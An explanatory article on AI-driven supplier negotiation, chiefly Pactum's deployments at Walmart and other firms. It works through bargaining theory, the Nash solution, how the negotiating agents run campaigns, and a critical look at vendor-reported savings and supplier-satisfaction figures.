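# Automated negotiation with small suppliers and the question of restraint

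## What is automated supplier negotiation, and who is on the other side?

Automated supplier negotiation is the use of software to bargain with the firms that sell to a large company. The software, called a negotiating agent, exchanges offers with a supplier over price, delivery or payment terms (the number of days the company has to pay an invoice). It can close a deal within limits the company set beforehand. Large retailers were among the first users. The suppliers it bargains with are mostly small, and many have not heard from a human buyer in years.

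In an invented example, one such firm has twelve people who repair shopping carts and supply spare wheels. A large retailer pays them $100,000 a year under a contract that neither side has reopened since signing it five years ago. The retailer emails the owner, calling the firm a good vendor and proposing to discuss the deal, with a link to a chat window. There she accepts some terms of service, reads how her delivery record compares with her competitors', and sees a question about what she would like to change, followed by a request for a discount. She can answer now or next week. If she agrees to an offer within the retailer's limits, the contract changes, possibly without anyone at the retailer having read the exchange.

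The outline comes from a demonstration that Martin Rand gave to Retail Dive, in which the imaginary supplier sold cheese. Rand was then chief executive of Pactum, the Estonian-American company behind most of the deployments that buyers have made public.

### Why buyers left the tail alone

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues), which two University of Arkansas professors wrote with Walmart executives, reports that about 20% of these suppliers signed standard terms, often without any negotiation. That is at least 20,000 firms. The trade calls them tail-end suppliers, because each accounts for a small share of the buyer's spending, and calls the total spent on them tail spend.

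Walmart didn't bargain with these suppliers because hiring more buyers would have cost more than they saved. Suppose, for illustration, that negotiating with the cart firm would win 2% off, or $2,000 a year, but would take a buyer twenty hours at $100 an hour. The buyer's time would cost as much as the first year's saving. Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, reported that one of Pactum's price plans was $120,000 a year for a licence, plus $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation. A retailer that closed 1,000 deals a year at the lowest fee would pay $720 for each. If the saving is still 2%, the smallest contract worth renegotiating falls from $100,000 to $36,000. At the highest fee the software would cost more than the buyer, so the advantage depends on the price and on having a great many contracts to spread the licence over, as very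 large retailers do.

Rand told Retail Dive that 80% of a typical large client's suppliers are too small for human attention, with contracts running from about $100,000 to the low millions. This need not conflict with Walmart's 20%, which is the share of suppliers that sign standard terms, not the share that get no regular attention.

Nobody knows how much money the tail holds. In *'Skype Mafia' Backs A.I. Startup Automating Contract Negotiations* (Kahn, 2019), Rand estimated that each company in the Fortune Global 500 had $100 million to $500 million locked in contracts it did not actively manage, or $50 billion to $250 billion for all 500. When Walmart's first pilot became public, Chain Store Age printed a Pactum calculation of $200 billion to $500 billion for the same companies. The ranges overlap only between $200 billion and $250 billion, and both come from Pactum, which sells automated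 negotiation as the remedy.

Neglect did not protect small suppliers. Nobody pressed the cart firm for a discount, but it also had no one to take its call when the price of steel rose. Remko van Hoek, lead author on the Walmart study, told Williams (2024), in *Cultivating Innovation at the Intersection of Academia and Industry*, that negotiation gave these suppliers a chance to discuss terms they would otherwise have had to accept. Rand made a similar case during the pandemic, when small firms short of cash wanted to be paid sooner and might have given a discount in return, but could not get a buyer's time. In a June interview in Procurement Magazine (2026), Pactum's side attributed the silence to procurement teams' lack of capacity rather than indifference. If that is right, buyers left most of the tail alone because they were busy, so their silence is not evidence of kindness.

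### How the practice spread

Rand, a former product manager at Skype, founded Pactum with the brothers Kaspar and Kristjan Korjus. Kahn dated the founding to late 2018, but Estonian World's *Estonian AI firm Pactum secures $54M in a funding round* gives 2019. Several early Skype people provided roughly the first $1.15 million. The first customer the founders described was a European online marketplace for chauffeured cars, which they did not name.

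Walmart aimed its first announced pilot at vendors of low-volume, niche products. The trial that most later accounts describe began at Walmart Canada in January 2021. It covered goods not for resale, in this case fleet services, carts and other store equipment. *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, from the supply chain managers' association ASCM, explains that these purchases were a convenient place to start because Walmart already had accurate data on their payment terms. Enough suppliers reached agreements that Walmart extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa. By early 2023 Pactum was advertising that its software had let Walmart negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at the same time, and Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* repeated the claim.

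By April 2021 Pactum's customers included the electrical distributor Wesco International, and the shipping group Maersk was planning a trial. Maersk later backed a $20 million funding round for Pactum. Pactum raised a further $54 million in June 2025, which brought its total funding to more than $100 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pactum raises $54M for its procurement automation platform* (2025).

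Pactum says it has more than 50 large companies as customers. Its *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* names Walmart, the grocery group Ahold Delhaize USA, the German retailer Otto Group, the online retailer Coupang and the manufacturer Honeywell, among others. "Already autonomous" is too strong for at least Ahold Delhaize USA. Sean Sieper, a director in its purchasing organisation, described the company's use in CPOstrategy's *How Ahold Delhaize USA and Pactum Are Bringing Agentic AI* (2026) as a pilot with selected suppliers, in which people oversee every negotiation. He expects that level of review to change as confidence grows.

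Honeywell has gone much further, negotiating payment terms, rebates and discounts across its whole supplier base, including firms it once considered too small to bother with, according to Pactum's *How Enterprise Procurement Leaders Are Putting AI to Work*. Pactum reports more than 2,500 completed negotiations covering about $500 million of spending. The average of roughly $200,000 is consistent with most of the suppliers being small, though an average can hide a few very large contracts. Such contracts do exist, as Estonian World reports a single autonomous deal worth nearly $100 million.

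Outside Pactum's own list, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as running AI negotiators at scale. That list groups together systems with different degrees of autonomy. According to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the logistics centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a human expert approves the final agreement at Maersk, Vodafone's system is semi-autonomous, and only Walmart's, of these three, closes deals without human approval.

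### Carts or cheese

The kind of supplier that receives the email depends on whether the software is buying store equipment or goods for the shelf. A cart repairer can offer the same service to a hospital or an airport, but a firm that packs a retailer's own-brand biscuits may have built its production line around that one customer.

The best-documented uses of automated negotiation are for buying goods not for resale, which the trade also calls indirect purchasing. Walmart Canada's pilot covered these goods, and at Ahold Delhaize USA the indirect purchasing team uses automated negotiation. In *Capture savings your team could never reach*, Pactum recommends starting with maintenance supplies, industrial supplies and services because these purchases are repetitive and "have a lot of margin", meaning the supplier's margin.

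There is less evidence of automated negotiation over goods that retailers buy for resale. In April 2023 Fox Business, relaying a Bloomberg report, still described Walmart's system as one for equipment the company uses, not products it sells. Days later, Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) reported that Walmart was extending it to transport rates, some goods for resale and mid-sized suppliers. MIT CTL mentions Walmart's agents negotiating replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items, which sound like groceries. A Pactum case study, *A leading grocery chain in Europe achieves SKU-level negotiation efficiency*, describes an unnamed chain that negotiates food and non-food products item by item in several countries. A December interview in Procurement Magazine (2025) describes retailers using agents to standardise payment conditions and allowances across thousands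 of suppliers. Allowances are typically sums that makers of retail goods give up for promotion or placement, so this also suggests negotiation over goods for resale. The short notices on Otto Group and Coupang in the July issue of Procurement Magazine (2026) do not make clear which kind of goods is involved. Honeywell is not a retailer, so the distinction hardly applies to it.

Taken together, this suggests that automated bargaining over shelf goods is real but that outsiders know little about its extent.

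### What makes a supplier weak

Defining a weak position for a supplier requires a few terms from bargaining theory, and the cart firm can serve as a numerical example.

Suppose the work costs the firm $80,000 a year, including $15,000 of rent and lease payments that it owes whether or not it keeps the contract. If the retailer left, the firm could put the same crew to work for other customers and clear $5,000. That $5,000 is its outside option, meaning what a party has if the two sides make no deal. The firm's reservation point, the worst terms it would accept rather than walk away, is therefore a price of $85,000. The retailer could hire a rival for $105,000, including switching costs, so it would pay up to $105,000 to keep the present firm. The $20,000 between those prices is the surplus, the total gain from the deal over both parties' outside options, and bargaining over the price divides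 it. At the current price of $100,000, the firm gets $15,000 of the surplus and the retailer gets $5,000.

Now take away the other customers. If the retailer leaves, the crew sits idle and the firm still owes its $15,000.

| | Firm with other customers | Firm without them |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of doing the work | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Result if the contract ends | $5,000 profit | $15,000 loss |
| Lowest price the firm would accept | $85,000 | $65,000 |
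| Highest price the retailer would pay | $105,000 | $105,000 |
| Surplus | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Price that splits the surplus evenly | $95,000 | $85,000 |

The firm without other customers is a dependent supplier, meaning that losing this buyer would badly hurt it. It does the same work at the same cost as the firm with alternatives, but the retailer could push its price down by $35,000 before it walked away, compared with $15,000 for the other firm. It would even accept $70,000, because it would lose $10,000 a year on the job at that price but $15,000 by refusing. An even split would still give it a price $10,000 lower than the other firm's.

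Price is the simplest case because whatever one side gains, the other loses. Negotiating other terms can increase the total surplus. If the owner would give up $1,000 to have her money a month sooner, and paying sooner costs the retailer only $400, a swap creates $600 of surplus that the old contract didn't capture. Rand bases much of his case for automation on trades like this, and told Chain Store Age that efficient negotiation is "not a zero-sum game". That is true of the swap but not of a plain discount, and a single negotiation may well contain both.

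### Small is not the same as dependent

A supplier is tail-end if it accounts for a small share of the buyer's spending. It depends on the buyer more when the buyer provides a larger share of its revenue and when that revenue would take longer to replace. Two suppliers may both count as tail-end by Rand's measure yet depend on the retailer to very different degrees. A pair of sign-makers with forty customers, who get $10,000 of their $200,000 in yearly sales from the retailer, would be annoyed to lose its business. A shelving manufacturer with fifteen employees, which gets $2 million of its $2.5 million in yearly sales from the retailer, would probably have to close.

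Some suppliers are both small and dependent on the buyer. In Rand's demonstration, a cheese vendor that sells a grocer only $100,000 a year says the grocer is its largest customer.

A retailer's ledger records what the retailer pays each supplier, but not what the supplier sells to others. In a Pactum campaign, an agent puts one request, such as longer payment terms, to many suppliers at once. Pactum promises proposals based on each supplier's own circumstances, but the data it asks the buyer to upload for a campaign consist of contact details, current terms and past spending. These data would not distinguish the sign-makers from the shelving firm, except that the shelving firm's contract is bigger and so looks more worth pursuing.

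Dependence need not harm a supplier. The University of Arkansas' *The King of Retail* describes work by Matt Waller and colleagues, who examined the accounts of more than 3,400 firms that sell to Walmart and Target. They disputed the common assumption that suppliers perform worse when powerful retailers squeeze them. Firms whose accounts researchers can gather in such numbers are probably far larger than a cart repairer, so the finding may not apply to the tail. Still, it is a reason not to infer exploitation from a difference in size alone, since a buyer may not use its advantage.

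A buyer who knew that the cart firm had no other customer could have asked for $70,000, settled at $97,000 and left it there. She may have liked the owner or worried about losing a reliable repairer. If she could have pressed further but chose not to, and no written rule required her to stop, she showed informal restraint. Stopping because she had another meeting would not count, though the owner could hardly have told the difference. It is hard to know how common such restraint was, and in much of the tail it could not arise because nobody was bargaining.

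Automation lets a retailer bargain with small suppliers thousands of times, but the retailer must set its limits in advance. If human buyers sometimes held back with weak suppliers without a policy telling them to, that restraint will not be among the limits unless someone thinks to include it. The supplier can also no longer take the purchasing manager to dinner, as Kahn observed in 2021. This prevents some favouritism, but it removes one of the few ways a buyer could learn how a small firm was doing.

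## How does the software run a negotiation?

A negotiating agent gets its information about a supplier first from the buyer's files and then from the supplier's own answers. To start a pilot campaign, a buyer gives Pactum a list of 250 to 300 suppliers with their contacts and current terms, and about 150 of them go into the campaign. The software estimates the savings before anyone writes to a supplier, and the campaign can start within two to four weeks.

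Suppose one row of the file describes a firm that repairs freezers for a supermarket chain. The chain pays the firm $200,000 a year and settles each invoice after 30 days.

### What the buyer decides in advance

Before launch, the chain has to decide what it wants and what it would give up to get it. When Kahn described the process in 2021, Pactum's negotiation experts asked each client about price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees. The answers set the targets, the acceptable trades and the red lines. Kaspar Korjus, Pactum's present chief executive, calls the full set of negotiable terms the contract space in *The Required Components of Autonomous Negotiations Platform*. The value function is the rule the software uses to score how much each term, or each trade between terms, is worth to the client.

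Korjus gives no formula, but a simple value function just adds up dollars. Say the chain's money costs it 6% a year. If it paid the freezer firm 60 days later, it would hold on to an extra $33,333 on average, which is worth $2,000 a year. A 1% discount is also worth $2,000. So, let's assume, is a twelve-month guarantee on repairs in place of the present three months, because the chain would pay for fewer repeat visits. The yearly value of a package to the chain is then:

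V = discount in dollars + $33.33 × extra days to pay + $2,000 if the guarantee is longer

The value function, V, does not measure what these changes cost the freezer firm. Korjus describes it as a way to stop the software from offering deals that create a loss for the client.

The chain also sets limits, which can differ by region or type of purchase, and the software works out an opening offer, or anchor. Anchors can change during a campaign. In Korjus's freight example, the software lowers the opening price if hauliers tend to accept the first offer and raises it if nobody will take the job. A haulier who accepts quickly therefore helps to lower the opening price for later hauliers.

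Some negotiations start when a condition set by the buyer is met. In Korjus's example, a 30% fall in dairy prices over four months would trigger requests for lower prices on dairy products. A buyer could also write the opposite rule and offer suppliers more when their costs rise, but Korjus gives no example of one.

### From the first email to a signature

The software next has to find the right person to contact. It takes contacts from the buyer's records or an outside data provider, and if it reaches the wrong person, they can name the right one. Pactum has an average of more than 30 standard emails, including reminders, for each type of negotiation. It also tests timing and wording. According to Korjus, savings in one product line were 10% better when the invitations went out on a Monday. Pactum also found that suppliers who answered "How are you?" with "Hello!" rather than "Great" were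 likely to drop out. It recommends letting them come back another time, because otherwise 60% of them leave within ten minutes.

The owner of the freezer firm then opens a page with the chain's branding. Much of the page may not look like a chat. Pactum's *The Significance of Supplier UI/UX in Autonomous Negotiations* argues that clickable options and tables of items often work better than free text.

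The software first asks questions to find out what the supplier cares about. Jacob Gorm Larsen, then head of digital procurement at Maersk, told Kahn that making the other side choose between alternatives gives a much better picture of the trade-offs that matter to both parties. An auction on price alone would miss these trade-offs and might drive away a supplier that was better on other terms. Herle makes the same distinction between auctions and automated negotiation in *Understanding Autonomous Negotiations*, noting that an automated negotiator asks about preferences and makes new offers in response.

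One way to do this is to offer several packages at once, all worth the same to the buyer. Negotiation researchers call these multiple equivalent simultaneous offers. The software can sample millions of combinations of terms to find suitable ones. The freezer firm might see these three:

| Package | Yearly value to the chain | Yearly cost to the freezer firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% discount, payment in 30 days | $2,000 | $2,000 |
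| Same price, payment in 90 days | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Same price, payment in 30 days, twelve-month guarantee | $2,000 | $600 |

The second package is expensive for the firm because it borrows at 12%, twice the chain's rate, to cover the wait for payment. The owner picks the guarantee, which costs the firm little because few of its repairs fail. The two sides together are $1,400 a year better off than before.

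She is still $600 worse off. She has chosen the least costly of three concessions, and she gains nothing by agreeing unless the chain offers something in return, such as more work or faster payment. In an example on Pactum's website, a buyer offers a supplier on 30-day terms three ways to move to longer ones, and the supplier chooses 75 days with an invitation to all the buyer's future requests for bids. The invitation costs the buyer almost nothing. It may be worth a lot to the supplier or nothing, depending on whether the supplier wins any bids.

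The package a counterparty likes best also reveals its preferences, which Harvard Program on Negotiation's *MESO Negotiation Strategies and Negotiation Techniques* lists among the method's attractions. *Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs) reduce the negotiator dilemma* (Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues, 2019) compared such menus with single offers in six experiments. The menus produced larger joint gains. They also produced better results for the side making the offers, which in a campaign is the buyer, partly because recipients saw a menu as a more sincere attempt to agree.

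If the owner makes a counteroffer, the software checks it against the limits. In another Pactum illustration, the agent asks for a 2% discount, the supplier offers 1.5%, and the agent accepts because 1.5% is within the buyer's range. A request outside the limits goes to a person. Once the parties agree, the software generates the new contract, sends it to both to sign, and updates the buyer's records.

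If she declines or never answers, Pactum lets the buyer relaunch the negotiation in one click. A busy owner who ignored the first email may welcome a second chance. But an owner who already considered the request and said no has to spend time refusing again, while relaunching takes the buyer almost no time.

### Scripts and language models

According to Pactum, the owner is mostly chatting with a scripted chatbot, though she may well assume it is something like ChatGPT. A scripted chatbot follows paths that its designers laid out and calculates its offers by fixed rules. A language-model agent composes its own messages and may also choose its own offers. The agents in *From Chats to Markets* (2026), for instance, write free text accompanied by a structured contract proposal, and a separate program extracts the price and other terms.

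Pactum uses both technologies, but for different jobs. Rules calculate the offers, and the negotiation follows scripts that lawyers have approved. Language models add data to supplier profiles, look for opportunities to negotiate and personalise messages. The June interview in Procurement Magazine likewise describes the underlying technology as rule-based and deterministic. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) describes Walmart's system as Pactum's language-model agents, but Pactum's description of its own product is better evidence. Walmart Canada's trial also began almost two years before ChatGPT came out.

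He, Chen and colleagues (2018) had proposed a similar division of labour in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*. They found it hard to control the strategy of a neural network that learned to bargain and to write at the same time, so they had one component decide on a move, such as proposing $50, and another put it into words. Their system completed more tasks successfully than earlier ones, and human evaluators judged it more human-like.

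Some evidence suggests that cheap language models still need this sort of supervision. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models without the usual safeguards, such as cost checks and human sign-off. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle tier did so in 0.6%, and the strongest in none. The risk of loss-making deals is therefore no longer much of a reason to keep the strongest models from setting prices. A buyer may still prefer rules because it can trace every offer back to a setting that somebody chose.

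In practice, a scripted agent won't offer the freezer firm better terms because of something the owner types, unless a designer foresaw it. If she writes that her van has broken down and money is short this month, the best she can expect is that the system will pass her message to a person.

### Who approves the deal

In the July 2025 MIT CTL article, Elena Revilla and Maria Jesus Saenz sort these systems by how much they do without a person. At the assisted stage, software prepares work but doesn't deal with the other party. For example, a utilities company uses a system from the legal software firm Luminance to find contracts it could renew early at a discount. The system drafts the contract, and perhaps the email, but a person does the sending. Regrello sells software that can model the effect of a 15% tariff on materials before people renegotiate prices.

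A semi-autonomous system can accept pre-approved clauses or adjust prices within limits, while people make the critical decisions. Maersk's and Vodafone's systems are semi-autonomous, as is the one Deutsche Telekom used for maintenance and operations contracts. Fully autonomous systems conduct the whole negotiation within set limits. The article's examples are Walmart's replenishment deals and the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices' use of Luminance to mark up non-disclosure agreements.

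The stages measure how much people are involved, not how advanced the technology is. A simple script can run a whole negotiation, while an advanced language model may only draft emails. A buyer can also use the same platform at different stages. Korjus gives the example of buyers who would leave a $1,000 purchase to the software but want to choose the winner themselves when there are three suppliers.

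Final approval by a person mainly protects the buyer. By then the supplier has agreed, and the approver sees the terms, the savings and perhaps the transcript. The approver won't notice that the new terms would put the freezer firm in difficulty unless something in the file shows it.

### Two objectives

The value function ranks packages by their value to the chain, but the objective determines how much of the gain the chain should try to take.

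Let B(x) be the chain's gain from a package x over its outside option, and S(x) the freezer firm's gain over its own. One possible objective is to take everything the supplier will bear:

maximise B(x), subject to S(x) ≥ 0

Another is to maximise the product of the two gains:

maximise B(x) × S(x), with both gains above zero

The second rule is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. Lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London give this product as (v₁ − d₁)(v₂ − d₂), where each v is what a party gets from the deal and each d is its outside option.

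For example, suppose the repairs cost the freezer firm $170,000 a year, and the firm could earn $10,000 by sending its crew elsewhere if it lost the contract. On the present terms, the firm would accept any price of at least $180,000, and the chain would pay up to $210,000 before switching to a rival. Under either objective, the software should ask for the longer guarantee, which is worth $2,000 to the chain and costs the firm $600. It should also leave payment at 30 days, because waiting until day 90 would cost the firm more than the chain would gain. The surplus is therefore $31,400, made up of the $30,000 between the two price limits and the $1,400 net gain from the guarantee.

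Under the first objective, the price falls to $180,600, which just covers the firm's costs, the guarantee and its outside option, so the chain gets the entire surplus. Under the second, the price is $196,300 and each side gains $15,700. Multiplying the gains favours an even split because, for a fixed total, the product is largest when the two gains are equal. For example, $15,700 times $15,700 is about 246 million, while $20,000 times $11,400 is only 228 million.

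In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) derived the product from conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. No other available deal should be better for both parties. If the parties would settle on a certain deal, ruling out some of the others shouldn't change their choice. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. Nash proved that only the deal with the largest product meets these conditions. When the parties can pay each other, and a dollar matters about equally to them throughout the range, they end up with the same money profit.

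He also assumed that the bargainers were equally skilled and fully understood each other's preferences. That poorly describes a freezer repairer facing software whose maker has run more than 50,000 supplier negotiations, so his solution is more useful here as a target that a buyer could choose than as a prediction. Some researchers treat it as a target for AI negotiators. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) argues that the common practice of training these negotiators on human dialogues does not reliably lead to Nash's solution.

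The Nash solution doesn't make up for a supplier's dependence on the buyer either. A bad outside option lowers the supplier's price under both objectives, as it did for the cart repairer, though by less under Nash's.

The figures so far also assume that the freezer firm loses the contract if it refuses, and this assumption matters even more than the choice of objective. In many campaigns, refusing may leave the old terms in place. In Pactum's illustration of a payment card campaign, for example, a supplier that declines stays on invoices. The present contract then becomes the outside option for both sides, and the only surplus to divide is the $1,400 from the guarantee.

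| If the firm refuses | Objective | New price | Change for the chain | Change for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It loses the contract | Chain's gain only | $180,600 | +$21,400 | −$20,000 |
| It loses the contract | Nash product | $196,300 | +$5,700 | −$4,300 |
| The old terms continue | Chain's gain only | $200,600 | +$1,400 | $0 |
| The old terms continue | Nash product | $201,300 | +$700 | +$700 |

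If the owner is sure she can refuse without consequences, even the harsher objective can't make her worse off, and the price goes up a little to pay for the guarantee. A plain discount makes sense for her only if she expects something in return, such as goodwill at the next renewal, or worries that refusing would harm the relationship. The opening email's description of the consequences of refusing may therefore matter more than the formula behind the offers.

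### Which objective vendors use

Software vendors' public descriptions don't make clear which objective the software pursues. Pactum's 2019 launch press release, as ChannelBiz printed it, promised "an unbiased resolution" in which the software evaluated both parties equally. That sounds close to the Nash bargaining solution. Two years later, Kahn described software that sought the most value for the large corporation while also trying to give the supplier a satisfactory deal. This is closer to the first objective, with some allowance for the supplier, though the size of that allowance depends on what "satisfactory" means.

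Korjus writes of increasing the total value available to both parties and of getting closer to Pareto-optimal deals. A deal is Pareto-optimal if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The $180,600 deal and the $196,300 deal are both Pareto-optimal, so the criterion doesn't distinguish between the objectives. Pactum's *With autonomous negotiations, even small suppliers become win-win deals* argues that fair deals with small suppliers are a strategic advantage for buyers. Neither source gives a formula.

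In the freight example, the software lowers its opening price when hauliers accept and raises it when they don't. This is a way of searching for the lowest price at which someone will do the work. That fits the first objective, at least for freight.

Fees give a vendor a stake in the outcome of negotiations. Kahn reported in 2021 that, besides its plan with a fee for each successful negotiation, Pactum offered one that gave it 25% of the client's first-year gains. The $120,000 annual licence counted towards that share, so Pactum earned extra once the gains passed $480,000. Another $1,000 off the freezer firm's price would then have brought Pactum $250. A fixed fee per deal would reward it for closing more deals, including modest ones. A trial cost $25,000.

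Those prices are out of date. Toolradar's *Pactum AI*, a page on a software comparison site, reports that as of October 3, 2026, Pactum listed no prices and only invited buyers to contact sales. Vendr, which also sells a negotiation agent, typically charges 1.6% to 2.4% of the spending it manages. On a contract the size of the freezer firm's, that would be $3,200 to $4,800 a year, regardless of how much the agent saved.

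### What the software does not know

Pactum's agents can draw on a buyer's existing contracts, invoices and demand forecasts, according to ITKeyMedia's *Estonian-born Pactum raised a USD 54M Series C round*. Over time they also build up a record of how each supplier has negotiated. A buyer's own systems would not normally contain the freezer firm's bank balance, borrowing rate or sales to other customers. Only the owner knows the costs to the firm, which are shown in the right-hand column of the table of packages.

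This makes maximising the buyer's gain alone much easier to automate than maximising the product. To maximise the product, the software needs an estimate of S(x), the supplier's gain. It could ask the supplier's owner, but if she knew how it would use her answer, she would have a good reason to exaggerate her costs. To maximise the buyer's gain alone, the software only needs to find the point where suppliers stop accepting, which it can do by trial and error over thousands of negotiations. A buyer could therefore end up close to this harsher objective without consciously choosing it.

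A buyer can learn some of what it doesn't know about a supplier from the supplier's choices. In another of Pactum's illustrations, for a service still in early access, an agent offers a supplier payment after 120 days or, through the buyer's financing programme, on day 10, and the supplier chooses day 10. It may be short of cash, or the early payment may have cost it little. A buyer that knows a supplier is short of cash could routinely pay it sooner, or could ask for a bigger discount next time for the same early payment.

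## What have buyers gained, and what does a supplier's acceptance show?

Most of what outsiders know about the gains from automated negotiation comes from the buyers or from Pactum. The fullest account is the 2022 Harvard Business Review article on Walmart. Two of its four authors were Walmart executives, one of them Michael DeWitt, vice president of strategic sourcing at Walmart International, according to *Understanding Walmart’s Automated Supplier Negotiations*.

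### The Walmart Canada pilot

The pilot lasted three months and involved 89 suppliers, five buyers, and staff from Walmart Canada's finance, treasury and legal departments. Talking Logistics, quoting the article, reports that the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 100 tail-end suppliers Walmart invited. Presumably 11 of the 100 never took part. The chatbot made 64 deals if the percentage is of invited suppliers, or 57 if it is of participants, and both are far above Walmart's target of 20%. Negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on negotiated spending, or $1,500 a year on a $100,000 contract.

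The target was a number Walmart had set for itself, not the result for a similar group of suppliers who had heard from a human buyer or received a letter asking for a discount. Some of the 64% might have agreed if they had only received such a letter.

According to the article's summary, each side gained something it valued. ASCM reports that Walmart told the software what it could concede on subjects including payment, termination and business expansion, so a supplier might have gained a longer notice period or a chance of more work. But the published results quantify only Walmart's gain.

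In a January 2023 press release, Pactum reported higher figures for Walmart, with deals reached with 68% of the suppliers approached and average savings of 3%. ASCM, relying on Forbes, reports the 68% as a share of *participating* suppliers. On that reading, if a third of the suppliers approached never took part, Walmart reached deals with only about 45% of those approached. The Harvard Business Review summary also uses "approached", so 68% of all suppliers approached is probably correct. Savings may have doubled because the software improved, or because Walmart had extended it to purchases with more room for a discount, such as transport.

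In April 2021, Martin Rand told Kahn that a large customer like Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% "in profitability" from each deal, and that one company was bringing in an extra $1.5 million a month. That percentage range is mostly above the savings that Walmart and Pactum reported later, possibly because profitability can include the value of better payment terms as well as a lower price.

### To 35 days, not by 35 days

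Walmart also obtained longer payment terms in the pilot, but later accounts differ on how much longer. A blog post by the packaging firm Packative gives the average extension as 35 days. The article, as quoted by Talking Logistics, describes an extension of payment terms "to an average of 35 days". Suppliers therefore waited an average of 35 days for payment under the new terms, and the extension itself was shorter. If they had previously waited 30 days, for example, the extension was five days.

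On a $100,000 contract, paying five days later leaves the retailer holding about $1,400 more at any time, and paying 35 days later would leave it holding about $9,600 more. Packative's table also lists the pilot's payment terms and 11-day average next to the later figures of 68% and 3%, as if they all came from the same negotiations.

Another Pactum case study, *a Fortune 50 retailer achieves 1.5% savings through early payment discounts*, describes an unnamed company, which could well be Walmart, that used the software in the United States, Canada and Latin America. The 1.5% was a discount for early payment, and the standard number of payment days didn't change. A supplier who gives such a discount normally gets its money sooner in return, so a 1.5% saving can come from a trade in one negotiation and a plain price cut in another.

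### About $420 a negotiation

Pactum reports on its website that, by late 2026, campaigns by more than 50 companies had produced over 50,000 supplier negotiations and over $21 million in discounts, including discounts for early payment. It also reports that 63% of the suppliers contacted start a negotiation. Among suppliers that agreed to wait longer for payment, the median extension was 30 days.

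Walmart reached agreement with 64% and later 68% of the suppliers it approached, a higher share than started a negotiation across all these campaigns. Few small firms would ignore an email from Walmart, so a less important customer should probably expect a lower rate of agreement.

The discounts average about $420 per negotiation. This figure is rough because both totals are minimums and Pactum doesn't say what period the savings cover. Many of the negotiations probably concerned only payment terms, and others must have ended without a deal, so the average discount among suppliers that gave one is higher. A few large deals may account for much of the total. Pactum's *How Honeywell is Running Autonomous Procurement at Enterprise Scale* describes a single negotiation that saved $65,000, as much as 155 average ones.

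Still, $420 is broadly in line with another of Pactum's results. According to Pactum, a consumer and industrial goods manufacturer in Western Europe saved over $1.2 million on $131 million of spending in more than 11,000 completed negotiations. That comes to about $110 a negotiation, or 0.9% of the spending. The purchases were mostly small, averaging about $12,000, and the company had not yet started using campaigns.

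In 2021 Pactum's lowest fee was $600 for each successful negotiation, on top of the licence, so an average discount of $420 would not have paid for the software. Prices may have fallen since, and Pactum advertises returns of "up to 15x" within a year, though that describes its best customers. Or many buyers may care more about longer payment terms than about discounts. A retailer that pays a supplier $100,000 a year keeps about $8,200 more on hand if it pays 30 days later. If its money costs 6% a year, as the supermarket chain's did in the freezer example, this is worth about $490 a year, slightly more than the average discount. Pactum's Dan Tunnicliffe told Procurement Magazine that in some negotiations standardising the terms has far more impact than the cost savings.

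Pactum also publishes percentage savings that are higher than the manufacturer's 0.9%. Its customer page gives a typical cost reduction of 1% to 7%. *A Fortune 500 distributor improves deal value by 4.2% with Pactum AI* reports that average improvement for an unnamed distributor with over 30,000 suppliers, though "deal value" may cover more than price. For everyday company purchases, Pactum's *Indirect procurement Run autonomously* claims average savings of 11% when suppliers compete for the order and 5.2% when there is only one supplier. The purchases may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that much of the 11% comes from competition rather than skilful bargaining.

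A buyer also has to measure the saving on a new purchase from some starting price. If it uses the supplier's first quote, a supplier who has learned to expect to be asked for a discount can quote a little more, and the buyer will record a saving it never made. Renegotiating an existing contract avoids this problem at first, because the old price is on record.

Outside researchers agree that buyers gain but give few numbers. The MIT CTL article reports significant savings at Vodafone but gives no amount. It also reports that Maersk's system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. A buyer would call this learning, but it may mean that the supplier does worse in each negotiation than in the one before. A teaching case from Thunderbird, Arizona State University's management school, also mentions difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships.

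### Six surveys

Pactum's main answer to worries about small suppliers is that they like the software. Pactum and the press have cited six different percentages for this. The first was 83%, in the January 2023 press release. Fox Business repeated Bloomberg's figure of 75% that April. The June interview in Procurement Magazine (2026) gave 80%. Pactum's *5 Reasons Why Suppliers Prefer Negotiating with AI* (2026) gave 85% and 90% on July 1, and *The Procurement Campaign That Gets You Better Commercial Terms* (2026), also from Pactum, gave 82% a day later.

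| Share | Whose suppliers | What they reportedly said | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Walmart's | They preferred the chatbot | A human negotiator |
| 80% | Walmart's | They preferred the experience and considered the outcome fair | Unclear |
| 82% | Walmart's, in a campaign on payment terms | They preferred negotiating with Pactum | A human negotiator |
| 83% | Walmart's | The chatbot was easy to use, and they liked being able to make counteroffers | Nothing |
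| 85% | An unnamed global retailer's | They would rather negotiate with AI | A human buyer |
| 90% | Those of Veritiv, a packaging distributor | It was the easiest negotiation they ever had | Any earlier negotiation |

Neither Pactum nor the press says how many suppliers were asked, how many answered, what the exact questions were, or whether suppliers who refused a deal could take part. Some of the six may come from the same survey.

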